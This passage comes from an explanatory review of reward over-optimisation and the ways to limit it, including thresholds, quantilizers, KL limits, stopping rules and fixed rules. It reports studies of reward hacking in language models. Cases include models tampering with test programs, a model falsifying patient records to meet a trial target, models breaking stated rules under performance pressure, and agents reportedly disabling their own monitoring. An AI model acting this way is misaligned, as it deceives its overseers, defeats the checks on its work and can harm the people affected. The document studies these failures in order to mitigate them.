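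In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of the model's line matched the real one, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and variety as a stand-in for true utility. When they trained the model on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell, much like the curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They call the reward score at which the average peaks that reward's *proxy point*.

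They then used the proxy points as thresholds in several ways.

| What the training aims for | Result |
|---|---|
| The highest weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL limit (the standard method) | Baseline |
| The same, but with each reward at or below its proxy point | Worse than the last two rules |
| Both rewards as near as possible to their proxy points | Worse than the last two rules |
| The smallest KL divergence that brings each reward to at least its proxy point | Better than the baseline |
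| The smallest KL divergence that brings each reward exactly to its proxy point | Best, by a small margin |

The fourth rule is very close to Simon's, since it requires a good enough score and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. Its intent score drifted above the proxy point during training, which may explain why the fifth rule did slightly better. The fifth rule also held up better than the standard method when the researchers trained both for three times as long. This is probably the best evidence that a threshold can limit over-optimisation in a language model, although the model was small and the task narrow.

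The thresholds had to be about right. Setting them 10 per cent too low made the model improve faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10 per cent too high let it over-optimise. A 10 per cent error is large here, because the intent scores in the single-reward runs went only from about 0.44 to 0.50. The two rewards also affected each other, so the best pair of thresholds differed from the two proxy points measured separately and worked better than they did.

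Moskovitz and colleagues found the proxy points by checking the model against their stand-in for true utility over ten training runs. They also tried a search algorithm that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, which used much less computing but still needed the same measure. They acknowledge that all their methods need at least some access to the true objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reran the approach with a reward model based on a language model and also needed such access. The researchers trained several times without a KL penalty, compared the scores with those of a gold-standard model, and used the most cautious proxy point they found.

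### Knowing when to stop

A simpler option for developers who can measure true utility is to ask people to rate the model at intervals and stop training when the ratings fall. Moskovitz and colleagues call this simple but expensive. It works less well with several rewards, because they may peak at different times.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, devised a stopping rule that doesn't require ratings during training. They studied agents in small artificial worlds, where how often an agent takes each action in each state fully describes its behaviour. With these frequencies as coordinates, every possible behaviour is a point in a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and behaviours further in that direction earn more of it.

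Training on the proxy moves the agent straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid. From there it can only move along the face, so it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance. At every new face it turns further from the proxy's direction, and its true reward may start to fall.

For example, the space could be a flat field where the proxy points north and the true reward points somewhere within 30 degrees of north. The agent walks north to a fence, follows the fence 45 degrees west of north, then meets a second fence that turns it to 70 degrees west of north.

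| Agent's direction | Proxy gained per metre | True reward per metre, if it points 30° east of north | True reward per metre, if it points 30° west of north |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 45° west of north | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 70° west of north | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. True reward can fall only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees, so the agent should stop when

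proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain in the proxy's own direction

When θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so the agent follows the first fence and stops at the second. Stopping there is the right choice if the true reward points east of north, but it gives up a large gain if the true reward points west of north.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in worlds such as grid mazes and branching trees, none with more than about a thousand states. In 30,400 trials with proxies at various angles to the true reward, fully optimising the proxy left true reward below its earlier peak 19.3 per cent of the time. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. Much of this loss was unnecessary, since about four trials in five had no fall to prevent. They recommend the rule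 only where avoiding over-optimisation is essential.

Instead of repeated measurements of true utility, the rule uses a single number, θ, which is the angle between the proxy and true rewards. The researchers could calculate θ in these experiments because they had created both rewards. They suggest that developers could estimate it from the amount of training data or by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour. The agent stops too early if the estimate is too high, and may do as badly as one without a stopping rule if it is too low.

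With best-of-n, the question is how many responses to draw. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term *hacking threshold* for the point beyond which more selection lowers true reward. To find it, they replace each proxy score with its rank among the model's ordinary outputs, from 0 to 1. The highest rank among n draws has probability density n × u^(n−1) at rank u. If r(u) is the average true reward at rank u, then

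true reward from best-of-n = average of r(u), weighted by n × u^(n−1)

Suppose true reward equals the rank, except that a small share of outputs with the highest proxy scores is worthless.

| Share of outputs that is worthless | Best n | True reward at the best n | True reward at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The best n depends on what share of the top-scoring outputs is bad, which can't be determined from the proxy scores alone. Khalaf and colleagues therefore use an algorithm, HedgeTune, that calculates the best setting from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. They describe this as a one-time calibration and suggest getting the true scores from an AI judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use.

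The sample must include enough outputs from the top. A hundred outputs chosen at random have a 37 per cent chance of containing none of the top 1 per cent. If the sample had none, true reward would seem to rise with every extra draw, and a developer who then chose n = 100 would get 0.36 instead of 0.81. It would be better to sample mostly high-scoring outputs, since best-of-n selects those.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, which would make the peak easy to find. This holds for proxies whose accuracy breaks down once, as in the table, but not for every proxy. Suppose outputs are worth 1 up to the 90th percentile of proxy scores, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that, except for the top millionth, which are worth 0. Average true reward is then 0.90 with one draw, 0.07 with 30, 0.99 with 5,000 and practically zero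 with ten million. Developers should therefore be wary of using a larger n than their calibration covered.

The researchers also tested a gentler method, *soft best-of-n*, which draws n responses and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring responses a better chance. In one test, a proxy ranked the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses in reverse order. From about 50 draws upwards, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They then used proxies trained on the labels of a gold-standard reward model, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning either method avoided the decline in true reward where over-optimisation appeared, though when a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was to ignore it.

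### Ceilings and targets

Instead of stopping early, developers can change the reward so that very high scores bring no extra benefit. Wang and colleagues list bounding and reshaping the reward among the defences against over-optimisation. The simplest version is a cap:

capped reward = the lower of the proxy score and c

Capping the reward at c without any other constraint makes the agent indifferent between all outputs that score above c, including exploits. The cap is much more effective with a KL penalty, because training then multiplies each output's original probability by an amount that depends only on its score. Every output above c gets the same multiplier, so an exploit gains no advantage over an ordinary good output. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the agent draws from the original model's outputs that score at least c, exactly as a satisficer with a trusted source does.

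In the earlier example of a thousand actions, an agent with a KL penalty chose the one exploit 18 per cent of the time. Adding a cap of 0.7 to the same penalty cut that rate to 0.19 per cent and raised average true value from −8.5 to 0.60. Someone still has to choose the cap, and the best value depends on how common and how harmful the exploits are.

*IR³* (2026) splits a learned reward into an estimated clean part and an estimated part that comes from exploiting faults. One of its training methods puts a ceiling on the average of the second part, raising a penalty when the average is above the ceiling and lowering it when the average is below. Because the ceiling applies only to the suspected exploitation, the model can keep improving at the real task. But this protects only against faults that the split has correctly assigned to the second part.

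Another approach is to train an agent to make its average total reward equal a set aspiration level. Dumas (2023) tried this in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, during a two-month internship supervised by Heitzig. Dumas points out that Simon's definition of a satisficer only requires reaching at least the aspiration level, so a maximiser also qualifies.

Dumas adapted *Q-learning*, in which an agent learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. In one variant, the agent instead aims for a value a fixed fraction of the way between the lowest and highest estimates at every step. With slot machines, where choices don't affect later options, aiming for halfway gives half of the possible reward. The result is harder to predict when choices affect later options. In one small example where the maximum reward is 20,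 aiming for halfway gives only 5.

Other variants start with an overall target and track how much remains. If the agent simply subtracts each reward as it arrives, chance can make its average total miss the target. Suppose the target is 10, and the first action leads half the time to an unavoidable total of 15. Even if the agent gets exactly 10 the rest of the time, its average is 12.5. Dumas's method adjusts the targets in different situations so that they average out correctly. This requires accurate estimates of how much reward each action will bring, whereas a maximiser only needs to know which action is best.

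The agents did fairly well with slot machines but poorly in an empty room with a distant exit. In a small boat-racing game, the careful method needed about a million training steps to match simple subtraction. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a forum post about the project, reports that agents in the slot-machine task underestimated future rewards early in training. They therefore began each episode by maximising, overshot their targets and later learned to avoid reward near the end of the episode. Their average reward was roughly on target, but an agent that maximises first could do the harm the target was meant to prevent before it compensates.

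These tests compare the agents' rewards with their targets and don't measure a separate true utility, so they show whether a learner can hit a target but not whether hitting it is safer. *Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025) uses satisficing for a different problem, the overestimation of rewards. It prevents this by limiting how fast a group of learners can raise their estimates early in training. A second phase then optimises aggressively.

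### Reasoning and coding models

Developers now train many language models on maths and programming tasks, where a program checks each answer and often returns only a pass or a fail. In that case, a threshold on the score of a single answer is useless, because a genuine solution and a successful cheat both pass. Developers can still limit training time, the target pass rate, or how far the model moves from a trusted starting point.

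Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, show how much the length of training can matter. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems that contained a loophole, and measured true reward on problems without it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. True reward peaked at 0.505, dropped to 0.19 after one pass through the data and was zero after two. A small KL penalty in the training didn't prevent this decline.

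Stopping at the peak would have kept 93 per cent of the highest true reward any method reached in the experiment (0.541). But developers would have needed the loophole-free test to find the peak, and anyone who could write that test could probably have removed the loophole. Choosing a target for the pass rate is similarly difficult, because developers would need to know roughly how many problems the model can solve without exploiting a loophole.

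Deng and colleagues propose restricting how the model changes. They train it briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, they allow changes only in those directions. True reward stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 after both one and two passes through the data. The method relies on examples that developers trust rather than on a score threshold.

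Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a small amount of cheating in the training data. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives models arithmetic puzzles that they can either solve or pass by tampering with the test program. When about 1.2 per cent of the demonstrations in initial training contained cheating, reinforcement learning made the larger models cheat nearly 100 per cent of the time within a few hundred steps. Models without this initial training didn't develop a habit of cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't limit this increase, but a 0.1-quantilizer whose base distribution contained 1.2 per cent cheating could cheat at most 12 per cent of the time.

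*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles and a set of demonstrations, 10 per cent of which contained cheating. A model trained only to pass the tests quickly learned to tamper with them. Models that learned only from the demonstrations rarely cheated but hardly improved at the puzzles. A method called VARL, which combines the test reward with the demonstrations, led to very little cheating and nearly matched the accuracy of a model trained on the true reward. This suggests that a trusted source can be useful even when it is imperfect, though the paper cautions that VARL won't always prevent cheating.

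## Whether an optimiser can exploit the rules themselves

A faulty score can't affect software that only restarts failed components, because that software doesn't use a score. But many rule-bound systems still contain an optimiser, which selects which rules to apply and when. A mistake in the objective can therefore affect what such a system does, even if it can take only the actions its designers listed.

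### Three rooms to clean

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues worked out when a proxy is safe to optimise. They compare *policies*, each of which specifies how an agent behaves in every situation. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of available policies in the opposite order to true utility. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and an agent can never lower true utility by raising its proxy score.

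Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | An extra scored room is worth at least as much as the one unscored room |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
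| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen (worth 3) |

Even an unhackable proxy allows some harm. With the first proxy, a robot that cleans all three rooms could stop cleaning the kitchen without losing any proxy reward.

The first proxy is unhackable because the robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. If it cleans only the attic, its proxy score and true value are both 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time, its proxy score falls to 0.9 but its true value rises to 1.9, so the proxy now ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

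Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When an agent can use any stochastic policy (one that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true utility does, or if one of the two rates every policy the same. The result still holds when the agent is limited to policies that score within some fixed margin of the best, so a threshold on the average proxy score doesn't make a proxy unhackable.

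A finite list of policies is more promising. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such list there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from true utility and still distinguishes between some of them. Their theorem originally required only two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this requirement, because with just two policies a proxy can only agree with true utility, reverse it or rate the two equally. The list needs at least three policies, and they must differ in more than one respect.

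This result is the best formal support for confining an agent to a list, but it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the designers' own proxy may not be suitable. Suppose a house has ten equally valuable rooms, and the proxy counts how many of certain chosen rooms are clean. The proxy is unhackable only if it leaves out at most one room, because a proxy that leaves out two or more ranks cleaning one counted room above cleaning two uncounted ones. Of the 1,023 possible choices of rooms to count, only 11 meet this condition.

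Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A dishwashing robot's proxy would count as hackable if it gave no credit for solving climate change, even though the robot would never do that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves true reward below that of a base policy. If the base policy cleans each of the three rooms half the time, its average true value is 1.5. Cleaning only the attic scores below that, and cleaning the attic and bedroom scores above it.

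The theorem about finite lists also assumes that the agent knows what each policy leads to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies agents with the right objective but a wrong model of the world, and finds that the same conditions don't protect them, even with a finite list. Short plans are safer. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most 1 percentage point. If the agent looks no more than about 11 steps ahead, one policy can't beat another by more than 1 unit in the model and also lose to it by more than 1 unit in reality. Reducing the error a hundredfold extends this to only about 101 steps.

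### What chooses among the rules

People use "rule-based" for three arrangements that give an optimiser very different amounts of room:

- **Fixed rules without search.** The conditions alone determine the action, although the rules may be bad. Developers who keep rewriting the rules to improve a score are doing the search themselves.
- **A search over permitted rules.** The designers list the actions, and an optimiser decides which to take and in what order. The repair software that Ghahremani and colleagues built is a mild version, since it chooses from a short list and acts only after a failure.
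- **A learned system with instructions to obey rules.** The rules are text, and the system may be able to take actions that they forbid. Whether it obeys depends on its training.

The engineers' main safety argument is that people can read and check rules in advance. This argument is strongest for fixed rules. If a search can apply twenty rules in any order, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions, too many for people to check one by one.

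### How permitted steps add up

Suppose a shop lets software cut the price of a lamp by 10 per cent whenever it predicts that a cut would help. The lamp starts at $100 and costs the shop $60. At a price of p dollars, the shop sells 220 − 2p lamps a week. The owner wants profit, but the software is scored on the number of lamps sold.

| Price cuts | Price | Units sold per week | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
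| 0 | $100 | 20 | $800 |
| 1 | $90 | 40 | $1,200 |
| 2 | $81 | 58 | $1,218 |
| 3 | $72.90 | 74 | $957 |
| 5 | $59.05 | 102 | −$97 |

The owner approved a 10 per cent price cut, which is a good idea the first time. The software repeats it without ever breaking the rule, and by the fifth cut the shop is selling lamps at a loss. A minimum price would prevent this if the owner thought to set one. A fixed rule allowing one cut per lamp would also prevent it, even if the rule's author had never considered the danger.

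*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a similar problem in a simulated epidemic. Each day, the agent could only tighten social-distancing rules by one stage, loosen them by one stage, or leave them alone. Its proxy included public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Agents with larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both illness and average restrictions low but reduced true reward, which included the political cost. Three possible moves a day allow about 10^95 different sequences over 200 days, so limiting the daily moves barely restricted the overall plan.

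Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four simulated settings. As agents became more capable, true reward fell for five of the proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Small networks learned to let cars merge onto a motorway. Beyond a certain size, the networks stopped the merging cars completely, which kept the more numerous cars on the main road moving fast. A designer who tested a list of permitted actions with a weak optimiser could therefore see no problem and still get a bad result from a stronger one.

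One of their tests does support coarse rules. When they rounded a car's acceleration to larger steps, which gave the agent fewer distinct actions, proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward was higher. Restricting actions can therefore reduce exploitation without preventing it.

Language models can behave in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had models play text versions of small grid puzzles. In *Boat Race*, a boat is meant to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. A hidden score measures its real progress. GPT-5-mini made almost no invalid moves, but it often kept stepping onto an arrow tile and back off it. Its hidden score averaged about 13, compared with 48 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps.

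The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of these failures may have been misunderstandings. When the researchers told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, which is still less than half of what the Thinking version scored without being told.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the visible reward. In Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor more detailed feedback on individual steps solved the problem in the tasks where the researchers tried them. In another puzzle, where the visible reward matched the real goal, the same training worked well at every size. The models could evidently learn from reward, so they failed in Boat Race mainly because the visible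 reward measured the wrong thing.

### When the agent can influence a rule's trigger

Suppose the shop adds a condition that the software may cut a price only if the lamps have been in stock for more than 30 days. Old stock is a sign that customers don't want the lamp at its current price. The condition works as long as the software only sets prices. If the software also decides how many lamps to order, it can order far more than customers will buy, wait 30 days and then cut the price. The age of the stock then reflects the software's own orders, so it is now weak evidence of what customers want.

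The rule's trigger has become a second proxy. The rule's author chose something easy to measure to stand in for the circumstances that would justify the action, so the optimiser has an incentive to produce that measurement even when those circumstances are absent. A rule is much safer if its trigger depends on something the optimiser can't affect.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a language model had to recruit at least 50 patients for a simulated clinical trial, using a program that admitted only patients whose test results were below a cut-off. Only 30 qualified. The model could edit the patient records, and it falsified the results of 25 others so that the program, which still applied its rule correctly, would admit them.

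A pass-or-fail check can become a proxy even if the agent can't alter its inputs. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies best-of-n with a safety check that discards any output it judges unsafe before the one with the highest reward is chosen. In the paper's toy example, 39 per cent of outputs are safe and pass, 1 per cent are unsafe but pass, and the check correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe outputs that pass have lower rewards on average, but their rewards vary much more. With one draw, about 2 per cent of the chosen outputs are unsafe. With 8,192 draws, nearly all of them are, because the highest reward almost always belongs to an unsafe output. Choosing at random among the outputs that pass keeps the unsafe share at about 2.5 per cent.

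Results with real models were milder and more mixed. Wachi and colleagues drew up to 256 responses to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With one reward model, the share of selected responses that passed the check but were unsafe rose from 9.1 to 13.4 per cent. With another, it fell to 6.8 per cent, because that model tended to score safe responses higher. A restrained method that stayed closer to random choice gave 8.7 per cent with the second reward model, so full maximisation was safer there. Restraint limits how much selection can amplify a check's mistakes, as well as how much a good reward model can correct them.

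### Rules as instructions

The model that edited the patient records had been told to recruit only patients who genuinely met the medical criteria. Li and colleagues built 40 scenarios like this one, in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. They tested 12 language models and used a panel of other models as judges. The share of runs in which a model deliberately broke the rules ranged from zero (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8 per cent (Grok 4.20), and was at least a quarter for most models. When the models were told they had to meet the target, instead of only being encouraged to, the rate rose for eight models and fell for three.

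These scenarios are stress tests, so the rates don't predict how often such violations happen in ordinary use. The wide range suggests that obedience depends heavily on the model. Zero failures in 40 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 9 per cent.

A system can also follow an instruction literally and defeat its purpose. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it correctly answered every time that the user wanted more than one, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the word. Other models, including the Qwen family, usually gave more. The researchers created this conflict by giving the models a competing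 goal, but a performance target can create the same conflict in real work.

In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safeguards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A model can also behave well because it misunderstands its task. One of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles tests whether an agent accepts being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect, so a model that understood the puzzle better might have behaved worse.

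### When the trusted behaviour is a prediction

Quantilizers and KL limits keep an agent close to a base distribution, which in practice is usually a model trained to predict people's actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model gives much weaker protection than staying close to the people it imitates.

A careful model might observe someone working for ten years in a place where it has never snowed. One explanation of the record is that the person always works normally. Another, to which the model gives a probability of one in a million, is that the person works normally until the first snowfall and then does whatever maximises the agent's proxy. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until it snows, so more snowless data cannot make the second less likely relative to the first.

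When snow falls, the model still assigns ruthless maximisation a probability of one in a million, although the real person would never do it. An agent that switches to maximising at that point incurs a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The total does not grow after that, because the second explanation predicts everything the agent goes on to do. A limit of 14 on the agent's lifetime KL divergence would therefore allow it to maximise its proxy indefinitely.

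Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised learner that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones. The KL divergence depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the new event and the agent's goal. More data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, which happens extremely slowly. A quantilizer has a related weakness, because its limit on harm applies to the average harm in the model's predictions, which may be higher than the average harm people do.

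An experiment with the language model Mixtral also tested part of the argument. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base model for the KL limit. With a limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Switching to silence used much of the KL limit at the start, but staying silent used very little more.

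With a KL divergence limit of 10, the agent moved partly towards silence. Another language model compared the conversations and judged the base model's teaching better than this agent's 85 per cent of the time. A KL divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often.

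The experiment supports the claim that an agent can move an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with little KL divergence. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the theorem relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. Mixtral is also far from the idealised learner.

They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of plausible explanations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1 and asks a person the remaining 30 per cent of the time. In the snow example, it would give ruthless maximisation a probability of zero as long as the first explanation stayed in the set, and no finite KL limit would then allow that behaviour.

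If the true explanation is in the set, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the real person. Requests for help also become rare over time. But the method needs people available to answer them, and nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out the explanation that matters.

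## How much performance rules and thresholds give up

A restraint that protects against a faulty proxy also holds back an agent whose proxy is accurate. Designers have to weigh the value lost when the proxy is accurate against the harm avoided when it is faulty. A restraint may also save computation in both cases. The evidence on these three effects is very uneven.

### When every score is accurate

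Suppose an agent draws options whose scores are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it takes the first option that scores above c, its final score is equally likely to be anywhere between c and 1. If it draws n options and keeps the best, its average final score depends on n.

average score with a threshold = (1 + c)/2

average score with best-of-n = n/(n + 1)

With c at 0.8, the satisficer averages 0.9, as in the earlier example of costly search. Best-of-100 averages 0.99, so the threshold gives up about 9 per cent. But the satisficer needs only five draws on average, compared with the maximiser's fixed 100.

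Part of that saving comes from accepting a lower score, so it is fairer to compare the two methods at the same average score. To average 0.9, best-of-n needs nine draws and the threshold rule needs five. To average 0.99, best-of-n needs about 100 draws and a threshold of 0.98 needs about 50. The threshold rule needs roughly half as many because the agent stops as soon as it draws an option that meets the threshold. With either method, halving the gap between the average and a perfect score takes about twice as many draws.

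Thresholds seem to give up little performance when scores are evenly spread, because no option can score much higher than 0.9. The loss is larger if a few options are far better than the rest. In this table, the satisficer always accepts the first option from the top fifth.

| How values are spread | First from the top fifth | Best of 100 | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 9% |
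| Exponentially, with an average of 1 | 2.61 | 5.19 | 50% |
| Heavy-tailed (a share 1/x² of options is worth more than x, for x above 1) | 4.47 | 17.7 | 75% |

Investments and research ideas may well resemble the last row. But a proxy with heavy-tailed errors can produce the same scores, and then the options that the satisficer misses are mostly ones the proxy overrates. Kwa and colleagues' thresholds worked well against such errors. A designer can't tell from the scores alone whether a threshold is giving up three quarters of the value or avoiding errors.

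### Three ways to repair a marketplace

Ghahremani and colleagues measured what fixed rules cost in their simulated marketplace, which they ran with up to 1,000 shops and 18,000 components. They made components crash, disappear or throw repeated exceptions, and compared three ways of planning the repairs:

- *Static rules* fix one repair for each type of failure, and an order of priority among the types, before the system runs.
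- A *constraint solver* works out the best repairs and the best order afresh each time.
- The *combined scheme* scores the permitted repairs for each failure, picks the one that adds most utility, and starts with those that add most per second of repair time.

All three approaches could choose from the same repairs, so the results reflect only how each one chose. The planning times below are in milliseconds, for the largest marketplace.

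| Failures at once | Static rules | Combined scheme | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 72 |
| 100 | 22 | 26 | 272 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 171 | 3,612 |

Planning time depended much less on the size of the marketplace than on the number of failures. With ten failures, the static rules and the combined scheme took about as long to plan for 18 components as for 18,000, because they examined only the parts that had changed.

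The combined scheme made the same decisions as the solver. The static rules did worse in two ways. They sometimes repaired less valuable components first, which lowers utility only until the last repair is finished. They also sometimes chose a worse repair, such as redeploying a component when replacing it would have added more utility, and that loss lasts as long as the component stays in place.

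The researchers measured success by *reward*, the utility that the marketplace accumulates over time. *Incremental Self-Adaptation of Dynamic Architectures* (Ghahremani, 2023) gives the totals for four simulated days, each with 1,116 failures. The figures below are those totals as shares of the combined scheme's reward.

| How the failures arrived | Static rules | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|
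| One at a time | 97% | 100% |
| In groups of similar size | 98% | 99% |
| In uneven bursts | 99% | 97% |
| In six very large bursts | 99% | 96% |

Fixed rules gave up 1 to 3 per cent of performance, but they beat exact optimisation when failures came in bursts. Ghahremani and colleagues attribute that advantage to the solver's planning time, since new failures can arrive while it is still working on the old ones.

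In runs of 30 simulated days, the static rules earned less than a tenth of the combined scheme's reward. Ghahremani explains that inferior repairs stay in the system and the losses from them build up. That could explain a growing gap, but a gap this large is hard to believe, because the static rules do repair the failures. The combined scheme's 30-day reward is also oddly high for one pattern of failures, at about 2,300 times its one-day reward. The single-day figures are probably a better guide to how much reward the rules give up.

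A second simulation used a news site with ten servers, which could change the number of servers in use and the quality of its pages. At 10,000 requests a minute, the solver took 13 minutes to plan, while the static rules took a fifth of a second. On replayed traffic from nine real days, the combined scheme earned the most reward. The solver usually came second, but it earned less than the static rules on two days with large bursts of requests.

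### What the combined scheme takes for granted

The combined scheme assumes that repairs don't affect each other's value, that each repair fixes its own failure without causing new ones, and that the software can calculate the added utility beforehand.

If repairs affect each other, the scheme can do worse than fixed rules. In the earlier example of a failed login component, an outside service was worth 28.5 and a restart 24. Suppose the payment component fails too, and its outside service is worth 20 and a restart 17, but using both outside services together lowers the total by 15. The scheme scores each repair separately, so it chooses both outside services and ends up with 33.5. A rule that restarts everything gets 41. The best plan, worth 45.5, uses the outside service for login and restarts the payment component.

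Ghahremani and colleagues recommend designing repairs so that they don't interact. They also tested repairs that often fail, with success rates as low as 25 per cent. All three approaches lost reward, and the solver lost the most because it had to keep replanning, but the combined scheme still came first.

A more basic assumption is that the utility function is right. The researchers calculated every reward with the same function that the solver and the combined scheme maximise. The experiments therefore measure how much computation rules save and how much value they lose when the proxy is accurate, but not whether rules prevent harm when it is inaccurate.

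Ghahremani came a little closer to testing a faulty proxy by giving the combined scheme a utility function learned from examples. With the learned functions that Ghahremani kept, the scheme earned at least 94.5 per cent of the best possible reward after training on 9,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the worst result on the most complicated function was 90 per cent. A slower model led to only about three quarters of the best possible reward, even though it predicted utility more accurately than a faster model of the same type. But all these models learned from correct values, so the experiments tested errors of prediction and not the effect of something missing from the original function.

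Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2017) give a good example of a faulty score in *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation*. They compared two predictive controllers on a simulated auction site. Predictive controllers have an advantage over rules that only react to events, because a new server can take minutes to start. With a reactive rule, servers started for a rush of visitors might not be ready until the rush has ended.

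One of their controllers, however, maximised a utility function that favoured using fewer servers. When every available set-up was too slow, the controller could choose the one with the fewest servers, which would make the overload worse. The researchers therefore added a fixed rule that favours the most servers in this situation.

Rules can also take a lot of work to build. Salehie (2009), in *A Quality-Driven Approach to Enable Decision-Making in Self-Adaptive Software*, tested an online bookshop, a news site and an internet telephone system. Software that worked from explicit goals performed at least as well as a common rule-based approach and took less effort to build.

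### Hybrid cars

A hybrid car must divide the work between its engine and its electric motor. One of the simplest rules starts the engine when the battery's charge falls below a set level and stops it when the charge reaches a higher one. *Optimizing Hybrid Electric Vehicle Performance* (Gómez-Barroso, Vicente Makazaga and Zulueta, 2024) reports that manufacturers still favour rule-based control because it is reliable and needs little computing power.

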